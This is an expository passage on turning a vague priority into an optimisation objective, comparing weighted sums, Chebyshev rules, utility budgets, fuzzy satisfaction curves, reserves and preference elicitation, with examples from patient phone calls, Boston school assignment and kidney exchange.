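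A weighted sum can find every Pareto-optimal solution if, for any mixture of two attainable results, some attainable result is at least as good on every goal. This condition holds when the set of attainable results is convex, meaning that every such mixture is itself attainable. Each Pareto-optimal result then lies on a straight line (or, with more goals, a flat surface) that has no attainable result beyond it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Some weights can be zero, but a zero weight may also let in solutions that are not Pareto-optimal, because the solver ignores the zero-weighted goal when it breaks ties.

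The planner can make the set convex by choosing at random. If she tosses a coin between the efficient plan and the older-first plan, the expected result is 129 units and a 75 percent share. That is better than the middle plan, which is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal, so the weighted sum no longer misses a Pareto-optimal plan. Qiu and colleagues prove in general that positive weights find all the Pareto-optimal plans and no others when plans can be randomised, but may miss some when they can't. Whether a coin toss is acceptable is partly an ethical matter. The older share would average 75 percent over many weeks, but in any single week it would be either 50 or 100, and a planner who wanted a balance every week would still prefer the middle plan.

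Xiong and Tambe state a stronger theorem, that a plan is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises a weighted sum for some weight. The three plans above are a counterexample. The theorem doesn't assume convexity, but its proof uses the separating hyperplane theorem, which requires it. Every Pareto-optimal plan does maximise some weighted sum if plans can be random, the number of calls is fixed, and the distance from the preferred mix is convex, as they assume for a later theorem.

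Even then, the theorem doesn't help the planner to choose. In the running example, all 201 Pareto-optimal allocations maximise the weighted sum when the bonus is 0.15, so technically the weighted sum finds them all. But if the modeller tried bonuses from 0 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05, the solver would return the default allocation for the three bonuses below 0.15, an arbitrary one of the 201 at 0.15, and the extreme allocation for the seven bonuses above it.

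Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, found much the same in an experiment with a game. A submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. The game has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, which curve inwards on a plot like the three plans. Shah and Jeewa trained a learning system with 11 different pairs of weights, and it ended up with only two of the ten solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest.

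### Other ways to combine goals

Qiu and colleagues recommend a rule named after the mathematician Chebyshev (they spell it Tchebycheff). For each goal, the solver calculates how far a plan falls short of the best attainable value and multiplies that shortfall by the goal's weight. It then selects the plan whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest.

In the running example, we can measure each shortfall as a fraction of the range between the default and the extreme allocation. Moving x calls gives up x/200 of the benefit at stake and leaves 1 − x/200 of the possible rise in older share unachieved. With a weight of 0.9 on benefit and 0.1 on older share, the two weighted shortfalls are equal at x = 20, which gives older patients 220 calls. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, x is 40. Each pair of weights now gives a different allocation, so the planner can strengthen the priority gradually. With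 equal weights, the rule also picks the middle plan from the three above.

The Chebyshev rule works less well when a system has to learn its plan from experience. In Shah and Jeewa's tests on the submarine game, it found three of the ten solutions, only one more than the weighted sum, while a method that directly builds up a set of Pareto-optimal solutions found nine. In another game, with three goals and 64 combinations of weights, the weighted sum found 12 solutions and the Chebyshev rule found 9. Shah and Jeewa suggest that the weighted sum did better there because fewer of the game's solutions lie in places that weighted sums cannot reach, although nobody knows its full set of Pareto-optimal solutions. Their learning method is also not guaranteed to find a Pareto-optimal solution with the Chebyshev rule, so the poor result may come from the learning rather than the rule.

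Computer scientists who work on constraint satisfaction describe these choices more generally. In a classical constraint problem, such as timetabling, each constraint either allows a combination of values or forbids it. When no timetable satisfies every constraint, researchers let constraints hold to a degree. In the weighted version, each violation adds a penalty and the solver minimises the total. In the fuzzy version, each constraint has a level of satisfaction between 0 and 1, and the solver maximises the lowest level.

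Bistarelli, Montanari and Rossi (1997), in *Semiring-based constraint satisfaction and optimization*, put all of these into one framework. A semiring is a set with two operations that obey certain rules. Here the set contains the possible levels of satisfaction. One operation combines the levels from several constraints, for instance by adding costs or by taking the lowest level, and the other compares the results. The modeller can change the kind of soft constraint by changing the semiring. Some standard techniques for simplifying classical problems also apply to soft constraints if the operations meet further conditions.

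As with the two managers' scores, the rule for combining levels can change which plan wins. Suppose we score the three rota plans on each goal, from 0 for the worst value to 1 for the best. The efficient and older-first plans each score 1 on one goal and 0 on the other, while the middle plan scores 0.37 on benefit and 0.5 on older share. Adding the scores puts the middle plan last, with 0.87 against 1 for each of the others, but ranking the plans by their lower score puts it first, with 0.37 against 0. Addition lets a high score on one goal make up for a zero on the other. A planner who finds that unacceptable shouldn't use a weighted sum, whatever the weights.

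### Penalties in systems that learn

Researchers have tried similar formulas on learning agents, which are programs that learn how to act from the rewards they receive. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, pass the score for each goal through a curve before adding the results, so that a bad outcome on one goal counts for more than an equally large gain on another. In one version, the main task counts in proportion to its reward, while the violation of a soft constraint is squared, as in the quadratic penalty above. As they point out, this agent will accept a slight violation for a large enough gain in performance, but the gain it requires grows quickly as the violation gets worse.

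They tested several curves in four small simulated worlds, where an agent had tasks such as delivering bottles without breaking them or closing doors after walking through them. The most successful curve was logarithmic for gains and exponential for losses. An agent using it learned faster than one using an earlier method with a fixed threshold. Because such results can depend on units, they repeated the tests with one reward or the other multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100.

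Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, build explicit rules into agents that play the arcade game Pac-Man. Their simplest rule forbids eating ghosts, which are normally worth 200 points each. The agent loses a fixed number of points each time it breaks the rule, and a search program tries 100 different penalties between 50 and 5,000. As the penalty rose, violations and the score both fell, until a larger penalty made little difference to either, much as raising p from 0.16 to 16 would make no difference to the calls. With the penalty the search selected, the better of two learning methods broke the rule about once in 200 games, compared with more than three times a game without a penalty. Its average score fell from about 1,500 to 840.

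The penalties became harder to set when a second rule required the agent to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. This conflicted with the rule against eating ghosts, and if the penalty for eating them was too large, the agent neglected the second rule. The search found a pair of penalties with which one learning method broke the second rule in about 4 percent of games and ate roughly one ghost per game, which is about as close as an agent can get to obeying both rules. With the same penalties, a different learning method broke the second rule in 41 percent of games and won only 18 percent of its games. Penalties may therefore need to be set again when a programme changes its solver.

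Neufeld and her colleagues also explain why they punish violations instead of rewarding compliance. In earlier work, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found that an agent rewarded for compliance may drag out its task, because it keeps collecting the reward as long as it hasn't broken the rule. In a phone programme, the fixed number of calls prevents the most obvious version of this problem, because the solver can't add calls to earn more bonuses, but it can still spend a call on an older patient who doesn't need one.

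## Writing the priority as a limit, a reserve or an ordering

A planner who would rather not set a weight or a penalty can instead require a minimum share of calls for older patients, cap the loss of task utility, set some calls aside, or use age only to break ties between allocations. A limit that changes the allocation still implies a weight.

### Minimum shares and utility budgets

Under a minimum share of 55 percent, the solver maximises task utility among the allocations that give older patients at least 220 of the 400 calls. In the running example, it moves 20 calls and loses 0.15 units of utility on each, or 3 units in total. This is 2.1 percent of the benefit from calls, or five engaged patients. A large enough exact penalty gives the same allocation, but the solver has to meet a minimum share however much utility is lost.

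The staff can meet this limit without a new solver. They rank older and younger patients separately, then call the top 220 on one list and the top 180 on the other.

With a utility budget, the planner instead states the largest loss she accepts, and the solver raises older patients' share of calls as far as that limit allows. A loss of one percent of 144 units is 1.44 units, which allows nine moves, so older patients get 209 calls, or 52.25 percent.

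A solver that maximises only the older share could waste the 0.09 units left over. It could take a call from an older patient with more schooling, for whom it is worth 0.33, and give it to an older patient with less schooling, for whom it is worth 0.24. The programme would lose 0.09 units and the older share would stay the same. To prevent this, the modeller runs the solver a second time, maximising task utility while older patients keep at least 209 calls.

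This general approach is called the epsilon-constraint method. It keeps one goal as the objective and limits the others, with epsilon standing for the value of a limit. It can find compromises that no weighted sum finds. With the three rota plans, a minimum share of 70 percent rules out the efficient plan, and the solver then picks the middle plan, worth 125, over the older-first plan, worth 114. A utility budget of 20 units leads to the same choice.

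When circumstances change, a planner who set a minimum share still knows the mix of patients in advance but not the loss, whereas a utility budget caps the loss and lets the mix vary. Suppose a health worker leaves and the staff can make only 300 calls. The default now gives older patients 100 calls and is worth 111 units. Reaching a minimum share of 55 percent requires moving 65 calls to older patients, at a loss of 3.5 percent. A utility budget of 1 percent allows 18 moves, which raise the older share from 33 to 39 percent.

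### The weight that a limit implies

The shadow price of a limit is the loss in the objective from tightening the limit by one unit. If the planner raised the minimum from 220 calls to 221, the benefit would fall by another 0.15, so the shadow price is 0.15 per call. With a bonus of the same size, making that move and leaving it would score equally. By insisting on 55 percent, the planner acts as if one more call to an older patient were worth at least 0.15 units, or a quarter of an engaged patient.

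She may find that easier to judge than a bonus. The modeller can ask whether she would accept one fewer engaged patient for four more calls to older patients. If she says no, the limit is too high. In the running example every move involves the same trade-off, so a no would count against any increase above the default.

In most populations the price rises as the limit does. Take the more varied population used earlier to illustrate small bonuses, with 400 older and 400 younger patients whose gains run evenly from 0.10 to 0.50 in each group. The default again gives each group 200 calls, worth 160 units in total. After x moves:

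1. The weakest younger patient who still has a call has a gain of 0.30 + x/1000.
2. The strongest older patient without a call has a gain of 0.30 − x/1000.
3. The next move therefore costs x/500, which is the shadow price.
4. Adding up the cost of all the moves so far gives a total loss of x²/1000.

At a 55 percent share, x is 20, the shadow price is 0.04 and the total loss is 0.4 units, or 0.25 percent. The shadow price rises to 0.08 at 60 percent and 0.20 at 75 percent. The same 55 percent limit implies almost four times as much weight on older patients in the running example as it does here. A planner who copied the limit from one region to another would unknowingly change her priority.

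Most linear solvers report shadow prices along with the solution, but these prices describe only small changes. With 300 calls in the running example, the shadow price is 0.06 until every older patient with more schooling has a call, and then it jumps to 0.15.

Modellers can also use shadow prices to turn limits into a scoring rule. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis did so for donor kidneys in *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation* (2013). In their method, a policymaker sets fairness limits on outcomes, such as a minimum share of transplants for a group of patients, and an optimiser maximises the years of life gained within those limits. The shadow prices then help set the points in a formula that ranks patients on the waiting list, so hospitals still get an ordinary points system.

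### Strict orderings and near ties

If a planner says that age should only break ties, the modeller can use a strict ordering, with task utility first and older share second. In the running example, only one allocation reaches the maximum utility of 144, so there is no tie to break and the older share stays at 50 percent. Reversing the order gives older patients all 400 calls, so neither ordering produces a slight priority.

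The effect of a tie-break depends on how finely the programme measures benefit. If its software rounded each gain to one decimal place, older patients with more schooling (0.33) would tie with younger patients with less (0.30), and age would decide who got 200 calls. Without rounding, patients almost never tie. Ties are more common in kidney exchange, because many plans can arrange the same number of transplants, and researchers there have built tie-breaks from survey answers.

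Estimates of benefit are rarely accurate to the second decimal, so a planner may want to treat close values as ties. Suppose the staff prefer an older patient unless a younger one's gain is higher by more than some tolerance t. The older patient then wins whenever her gain plus t is at least the younger patient's gain, so the tolerance is equivalent to giving older patients a bonus of t. If the planner instead applies the tolerance to whole allocations, and counts any within 1 percent of the best as equal, she gets the utility budget and its nine moves.

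### Satisfaction curves for vague words

The limits so far have exact cutoffs. An allocation with 219 calls to older patients fails the 55 percent rule and one with 220 passes, although nobody who says "slightly" has such a boundary in mind. *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment* (Bellman and Zadeh, 1970) proposed a way to make limits gradual. One of its examples is the requirement that a cost "should not be substantially higher than" some figure. The modeller draws a curve that assigns each possible cost a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1. The modeller also draws curves for goals and treats them in the same way as constraints. An allocation's score is its lowest degree of satisfaction, and the solver looks for the allocation with the highest score.

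For the planner's instruction, the modeller might draw these two curves:

- "Slightly more" has satisfaction 0 at the default share of 50 percent and rises in a straight line to 1 at 55 percent. After x moves it is x/20.
- "Marginal loss" has satisfaction 1 when nothing is lost and falls in a straight line to 0 at a loss of 3 percent, or 4.32 units. After x moves it is 1 − 0.15x/4.32, or 1 − x/28.8.

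One curve rises with x and the other falls, so the lower of the two is highest near where they cross, at about 11.8 moves. With 12 moves the degrees are 0.60 and 0.58. With 11 they are 0.55 and 0.62, which is worse because the lower degree is 0.55 instead of 0.58. The solver therefore moves 12 calls, for an older share of 53 percent and a loss of 1.25 percent.

Hans-Jürgen Zimmermann showed in the 1970s that an ordinary linear solver can handle such a problem if the curves are straight lines and everything else is linear. The modeller adds one variable for the lowest degree of satisfaction, requires it to be no higher than the value of any curve, and maximises it. The result resembles the Chebyshev rule, except that the planner defines full success and complete failure instead of setting weights.

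Someone still has to choose the end points of the curves, but mistakes in them have a limited effect here. If satisfaction with the loss reached 0 at 2 percent instead of 3, the solver would move 10 calls, and if it reached 0 at 5 percent, the solver would move 14. The curve for "slightly more" should also fall again at high shares, since 80 percent is not slightly more than 50. In the running example, the loss stops the solver long before it reaches such shares.

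Fine's blob counts against this method as a theory of meaning, because the method calculates the degree for an "and" sentence only from the degrees of its parts. A modeller can still use the curves to find a compromise if that theory is wrong, but she needs the planner to agree that 0.6 on one curve is about as satisfactory as 0.6 on the other.

### How much fairness rules can cost

Operations researchers have worked out how much some limits can reduce the total in the worst case. The price of fairness is the share of the highest possible total that is lost when the solver has to follow a fairness rule. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao and Ding, 2023) credits the term to the 2011 paper *The Price of Fairness* by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis.

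One rule they study is max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off recipient as well off as possible. Suppose that one plan gives Ana 1 unit and Bea 0.5, that another gives Bea 1 and Ana nothing, and that any mixture of the two is possible. The most efficient plan has a total of 1.5. The max-min rule mixes the plans two to one, so each woman gets two-thirds of a unit, and the total falls to 1.33. That is a loss of 11 percent, the largest possible for two people who could each get the same amount if the solver served only them. For n people the largest possible loss is

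1 − 4n/(n + 1)²,

which is 67 percent for ten people and 96 percent for a hundred. For proportional fairness, which picks the highest product of the recipients' benefits as the Nash rule does, the 2011 bound is 1 − (2√n − 1)/n, or 47 percent for ten people. Cao and Ding find the exact worst case for proportional fairness at every n, and extend the results on both rules to recipients who could not all get the same amount.

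These are worst cases, and the loss may be much smaller in ordinary problems. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) studies the loss from max-min fairness when utilities are random draws, and notes that it may stay small when people have similar utilities.

Neither rule matches the planner's wish well. In the running example, max-min fairness among the four groups gives them 78, 93, 102 and 127 calls, in the order of the original table, so that each group gets about 30.5 units of benefit. The older share is 55 percent, the same as under the minimum share, but the loss is 21.8 units instead of 3. Proportional fairness gives each group 100 calls, which loses 18 units and leaves the older share at 50 percent. A planner who asked for "fairness" when she meant a slight priority for older patients could lose about seven times as much benefit for the same older share.

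In *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) observe that the "right" objective can be fairly nebulous. They study a family of rules with one adjustable number, α. When α is 0, only the total counts. At 1 the rule is proportional fairness, and as α grows the rule approaches max-min fairness. The planner can adjust α gradually, but α reflects concern for whoever is worst off and doesn't take age into account.

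### Reserved places and the order of filling

A reserve sets aside a number of places for members of a group. Some members would have got a place anyway, so whoever writes the rule has to decide whether they fill reserved places or open ones. People often overlook this choice and treat a reserve as the same thing as a minimum share.

Boston's public schools show what can happen when nobody makes that decision deliberately. Courts ordered the city to desegregate its schools in the 1970s. When it stopped using race to assign pupils in 1999, many residents wanted a return to neighbourhood schools, while others wanted to keep parents' right to choose. The school committee compromised. Children from the surrounding "walk zone" would have priority for half of each school's seats, and the other half would be open to everyone on equal terms.

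Yet the proportion of neighbourhood pupils at popular schools stayed at around 50 percent, when neighbourhood children should have filled the reserved half and won some of the open seats too. *Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) explains why, using the example of a single school with 100 seats and 200 applicants, half of them from the walk zone. A lottery ranks the applicants, and the top 100 happen to include 50 from each group.

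If the school has no reserve, it admits the top 100, of whom 50 come from the neighbourhood. Boston's software filled the reserved seats before the open ones:

1. The 50 neighbourhood children with the best lottery numbers took the 50 reserved seats.
2. The other 50 neighbourhood children then competed for the open seats with all 100 children from elsewhere.
3. These remaining neighbourhood children all had poor lottery numbers, so the 50 open seats went to children from elsewhere.

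The result is again 50 and 50, the same as with no reserve. If the school had filled the open seats first, the children with the top 50 numbers would have taken them, 25 from each group. The reserved seats would then have gone to another 50 neighbourhood children, for a total of 75.

In the real system, children applied to many schools. Each child first applied to their favourite, which provisionally kept its best applicants and rejected the rest. The rejected children then applied to their next choice, and this continued until nobody was rejected. Dur and colleagues reran the process on the families' actual rankings and lottery numbers from 2009 to 2012. The table gives their results for the 8,333 applicants to K1, the year for four-year-olds.

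| Rule | Applicants assigned to a walk-zone school |
|---|---|
| No neighbourhood priority | 46.2% |
| Half the seats reserved, reserved seats filled first | 46.6% |
| Boston's actual system | 47.2% |
| Half the seats reserved, open seats filled first | 54.8% |
| Neighbourhood priority at every seat | 57.4% |

Only 3 percent of these children would have had a different assignment if the city had abolished the priority, compared with 19 percent if it had extended the priority to every seat. Keeping the same reserve but reversing the order in which seats are filled accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between no priority and full priority. If the open seats had been filled first, the city would have needed to reserve only 5 to 10 percent of seats to get Boston's actual result. Dur and colleagues describe the policy in practice as closer to a 10-90 compromise than a 50-50 one.

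They give two reasons why the remaining neighbourhood children did so badly in the open half: their lottery numbers were poor, and children from elsewhere outnumbered them two to one. A fresh lottery for the open seats would remove only the first disadvantage. In the one-school example, neighbourhood children could then expect about 17 of the open seats, for a total of 67. In the K1 data, a second lottery raised the figure only from 46.6 to 48.4 percent and left slightly more children without a place.

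Dur and colleagues prove that, at a single school, adding a reserved seat or moving one later in the order can never reduce the number of reserve-eligible pupils admitted. But across a whole city, either change can reduce the total. In one example with three schools and seven pupils, an extra reserved seat sets off a chain of rejections, and the number of pupils placed in a school where they are eligible for a reserve falls from four to three. They found no sign of such reversals in the Boston data.

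Some reserve systems specify the order in which seats are filled. At many Indian engineering colleges, an applicant from a disadvantaged caste who qualifies without the reserve takes an ordinary seat, so the reserved seats go to people who would otherwise have missed out. An Indian Supreme Court judge warned in the 1970s that the "top creamy layer" of a disadvantaged group could take the benefit of a reservation.

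The findings reached Boston during a new debate about school assignment in 2012 and 2013. Supporters of neighbourhood schools were upset to learn that their half of the compromise had done almost nothing. Supporters of choice wanted to keep the order as it was or drop the reserve altogether. On the night of the vote, the superintendent, Carol Johnson, recommended in a letter to the school committee that the reserve be dropped, which Oliveira and Ruch (2013) called a surprise change in the *Jamaica Plain Gazette*. The new plan limited each family to a list of schools based partly on the child's address, so distance still mattered, but through the list instead of the reserve.

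The same thing can happen with phone calls. In the more varied population, suppose the planner reserves half of the 400 calls for older patients. If the solver fills the reserved calls first, the 200 strongest older patients take them and the 200 strongest younger patients take the rest, which is the default allocation. If it fills the open calls first, those go to 100 patients from each group, and the reserve then adds 200 more older patients. Older patients then get 75 percent of the calls, and the programme loses 6.25 percent of the benefit. To give older patients 55 percent of the calls when the open calls are filled first, the planner needs to reserve only 40.

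In the original running example, the order doesn't affect a reserve of 200, because the younger patients with more schooling outrank every older patient and take all the open calls either way. A modeller who tested the reserve only on that population wouldn't notice the problem.

Planners are also unlikely to notice it without help. *Reversing Reserves* (Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sonmez, 2020) surveyed 1,013 people in the United States about choices between reserve policies. It concludes that the public widely misunderstands reserves, and that people can support policies that serve their interests badly.

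### Reserves for scarce COVID-19 treatments

Early in the pandemic, medical ethicists published principles for rationing ventilators and intensive-care beds. They acknowledged that people would weigh the values differently, and called for fair and consistent procedures. Tayfun Sönmez, one of the economists behind the Boston study, recounts in *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) that he, Parag Pathak and Utku Ünver looked at how hospitals and states were applying these principles and decided their expertise could help.

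Bumin Yenmez and his co-authors proposed reserves. The usual alternative is a points system, which ranks all patients on one list and adds points for features such as being a health worker. Like a bonus, the points can have no effect or give health workers every ventilator. With a reserve, officials can decide that health workers have priority for 20 of 100 ventilators and compete on ordinary terms for the rest.

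Each category can also have its own ranking. One part of the supply might go to the patients most likely to survive, another to health workers in order of their exposure, and a third to patients chosen by lottery. Officials who disagree about how to weigh survival against service to others can then negotiate the size of each category. The trade-off remains, since every reserved unit has a shadow price, but they can discuss it in terms of ventilators instead of points.

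When a patient qualifies for more than one reserve, the choice of which reserve to use can change how many people are treated. Suppose a hospital has two courses of an antiviral drug, one reserved for health workers and one for medically vulnerable people. Its two patients are a nurse with lung disease, who qualifies for both, and a healthy doctor, who qualifies only as a health worker. If the nurse takes the health workers' course, the doctor gets nothing and the other course goes unused. If she takes the course for vulnerable patients, the hospital can treat both.

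*Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (2021) looks for rules that avoid such waste while respecting each category's ranking. The rules must also be strategyproof, meaning that no patient can do better by misreporting her situation, such as by hiding that she belongs to a category.

### Changes that nobody asked for

When the solver moves 20 calls to reach the 55 percent share, the calls also shift from patients with more schooling to patients with less, because every older patient with more schooling already has a call. The planner asked only about age, though ARMMAN might welcome this shift because it wants to reach women with less education.

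She can't remove this side effect with another rule. If she also required that all calls go to patients with more schooling, the 55 percent share would be impossible, because only 200 older patients qualify. With 300 calls the side effect disappears, because the solver can make all 65 moves among patients with more schooling.

The calls could also shift between income groups. Patients with high and low incomes gain equally from a call, so the solver could take all 20 calls from younger patients with low incomes and give them to older patients with high incomes. A strict ordering that breaks ties in favour of low incomes would instead move the calls from younger patients with high incomes to older patients with low incomes, and the loss would still be 3 units. The modeller can spot such shifts by comparing the calls before and after by every feature on record, including those the instruction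 doesn't mention.

### Choosing a form for "slightly"

The table compares the forms in the running example and in the more varied population. The figures in brackets are losses as a percentage of the benefit from calls.

| Form | What the planner has to decide | Older share, running example | Older share, varied population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share | A share, here 55% | 55% (2.1%) | 55% (0.25%) |
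| Utility budget | A loss, here 1% | 52.25% (0.9%) | 60% (1%) |
| Target share within a utility budget | Both of these | 52.25% (0.9%) | 55% (0.25%) |
| Satisfaction curves | Where each curve starts and ends | 53% (1.25%) | 54.75% (0.2%) |
| Strict ordering | Which goal comes first, here utility | 50% (0) | 50% (0) |
| Reserve of half, filled first | The size and the order | 50% (0) | 50% (0) |
| Reserve of half, filled last | The size and the order | 50% (0) | 75% (6.25%) |

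In the planner's sentence, "slightly" limits how far the mix of patients should change, and "marginally" limits the loss of utility. A minimum share captures only the first limit, and in the running example the resulting loss is twice the 1 percent that the planner might regard as marginal. A utility budget limits only the loss, so in the varied population, where moving calls loses little utility, it raises the older share by ten points, which is arguably more than slight.

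A target share within a utility budget respects both. The solver moves calls towards 55 percent until it reaches the target or has used up the budget. It runs out of budget first in the running example, but reaches the target in the varied population. Satisfaction curves give similar results and suit a planner who can say what would delight her and what would be unacceptable, but not where to draw a line in between.

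To set a target share, the planner has to know the default share, since a target at or below it changes nothing. To set a budget, she has to understand the units of task utility, and the modeller can help by translating 1 percent into two or three engaged patients. Setting a reserve requires the most knowledge, because she can't predict the effect of a given size and order without knowing how the group's members rank against everyone else.

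A combined limit can still leave older patients no better off. If moving one call caused a loss larger than the whole budget, the solver would return the default and the planner might assume it had followed her instruction. The modeller should report the number of calls moved and which limit stopped the solver, so the planner can decide whether to allow a larger loss.

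## Asking people for the size of the priority

Somebody has to supply a number for every form of the priority, whether it is a bonus, a target share or a limit on the loss. A solver cannot use the planner's answer to the obvious question, "How important is age, from 1 to 10?"

Suppose the planner gives task utility an 8 and the older share a 4, so age seems to matter half as much. To combine the two goals, the modeller puts each on a scale from its worst value to its best. The worst value of task utility could be the 114 units that calls add when older patients get all of them. The scale then covers 30 units. Half of that, spread over the 200 calls that could move, is a bonus of 0.075 per call, and the solver keeps the default. The worst value could also be zero, for a week with no calls. The scale then covers 144 units, so the same ratings give a bonus of 0.36 per call, and older patients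 get all 400 calls.

A weight means nothing without the range it applies to. Price is important to most car buyers, but it hardly matters if all the cars on offer cost within 50 dollars of each other. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney has long warned against rating a goal's importance without specifying its range. In 1995, Gregory Fischer tested whether people adjust their weights when a range changes, and found that they did so more when they had to trade one goal against another than when they only rated importance.

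### Questions about trade-offs

Swing weighting builds the ranges into the question. In the running example it goes like this:

1. The modeller describes a plan that is at its worst on both goals, with 190 additional engaged patients and an older share of 50 percent.
2. The modeller asks: "You can improve one of these. Would you rather raise the number of patients from 190 to 240, or the older share from 50 to 100 percent?"
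3. The planner picks the patients. The modeller scores that improvement as 100 and asks what the other one is worth on the same scale.
4. She says 40. The full rise in older share is then worth 40 percent of 50 patients, which is 20 patients or 12 units. Spread over 200 calls, that is a bonus of 0.06.

This bonus changes nothing in the running example. Only an answer above 100 would change the result, because the full rise in the older share means exactly 50 fewer patients. In the more varied population used earlier, a bonus of 0.06 moves 30 calls and raises the older share to 57.5 percent.

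The question is flawed because it asks about a 100 percent share, which she never wanted. The modeller can instead ask about smaller swings, such as raising the older share from 50 to 55 percent or the number of patients from 235 to 240. Suppose she scores the patients at 100 and the older share at 120. Five percentage points are then worth six patients, or 3.6 units over 20 calls, which is 0.18 a call. Both of her answers can be sincere, because the first few extra calls to older patients may matter more to her than the last few. In that case, no constant bonus represents her view. An exact penalty of 0.18 for each call short of 220 would come closer, and the solver would then reach 55 percent.

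Health economists often use a different question, the person trade-off. Here the modeller could ask: "Programme A would bring back 100 younger patients. Programme B costs the same but would bring back only older patients. How many would B have to bring back to be as good as A?" If the planner says 80, each older patient's return counts as much as the return of 1.25 younger patients. This answer is a multiplier rather than a bonus because the question is about patients who come back, not calls.

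For an older patient with less schooling, whose call is worth 0.24, a multiplier of 1.25 adds 0.06. This matches the first swing answer, so the modeller has some reason to trust both. If they had differed, she could have reconsidered. She would have to say 61 or fewer to move any calls in the running example.

She might also answer 100, because every patient's return matters equally. That seems to contradict her instruction, but it may only mean that she wants older patients to get more contact, whatever the effect. In that case, the modeller should ask her about calls.

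### Weights from choices between patients

Most people find it easier to choose between two patients than to say how many of one kind equal 100 of another. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues turned such choices into weights. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and a solver looks for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants.

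First, 100 people online were asked to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had used it as an example. Another 289 people then each compared eight invented patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission.

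The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient profile a score p and assumes that people choose profile i over profile j with probability

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got a score of 1, and a 70-year-old who was otherwise the same got 0.07. The model thus predicts that people would choose the younger of the two 93 percent of the time. (These participants wanted the opposite priority from the planner's.)

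If a solver used these scores as weights, one transplant for the younger patient would count as much as 14 for older ones. The participants agreed almost unanimously on who should get a single kidney, but they could do so even if each had only a slight preference, and none of them said anything like 14 to 1. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps between scores may not show how much more important one patient is than another. They never asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients, so they use the scores only to break ties between plans that achieve the largest possible number of transplants.

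Even as a tie-break, the scores had a large effect on which patients were matched. In 20 simulations of five years each, the solver matched about 62 percent of pairs with or without the scores. With them, it matched patients with the highest-scoring profile nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those where the patient has blood type O.

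The researchers then replaced the scores with eight nearly equal ones, running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, and the results barely changed. They conclude that only the ranking matters. That is plausible for a tie-break, where no weight can reduce the number of transplants. In the phone programme, the weight is traded off directly against task utility, so its exact size can matter a great deal.

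### Asking the same question again

A fitted weight is only useful if people would give roughly the same answers next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled to make the repetition less obvious. They ran two studies and analysed the answers of people who completed at least half of the questions, 19 in one study and 52 in the other.

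When one patient was clearly the stronger candidate, people who saw the same case repeatedly gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time. In the second study's three controversial cases, they departed from it 12 to 14 percent of the time. In one of these, the first patient would gain 10 years from a transplant, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The first study's harder cases were less divisive, and people departed from their usual answer 5 to 10 percent of the time. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one repeated case, and some chose each patient equally often in a controversial case.

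Boerstler and colleagues estimated weights for each participant and used them to score each patient. The smaller the gap between the two patients' scores, the more often that participant switched from their usual choice. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, since people took longer over the answers where they switched.

They also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 percent of the time, and models of different people agreed about 74 percent of the time. For an invented participant who followed one rule perfectly, models fitted to different sessions agreed only about 88 percent of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule exactly. If real people's rules are about as easy to learn as the invented one, more than half of the disagreement between models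 of the same person may come from the small number of answers.

The unstable answers are still a problem for anyone who wants a precise weight, because close cases determine it. A planner who would never give up an engaged patient for one extra call to an older patient tells the modeller only that her weight is below 0.6. To narrow it down, the modeller has to ask about trade-offs she finds difficult. If her true weight is near 0.15, she may say on Monday that four more calls to older patients are worth losing one engaged patient, and deny it on Thursday. The solver would give older patients all 400 calls after the first answer and 200 after the second.

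### Whether weights capture people's reasons

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public about similar kidney cases. Half used cut-offs or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because the suffering seemed enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Others looked at a second feature only if the patients were close on the first. As they talked, four people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life.

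The interviewers also showed them five descriptions of how people decide. Many thought that adding up weighted features was closest to what they did, but when asked for the weights, they could only say which were larger. A planner who says "slightly" would have much the same difficulty giving a number.

In a follow-up, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) try to model such habits directly. They estimate a curve for each feature instead of a single weight, and let one feature change the curve for another. They tested this on Boerstler and colleagues' data. Their best version predicted 90 percent of choices in both studies. An ordinary weighted sum predicted 90 and 89 percent, so the two methods were almost equally accurate.

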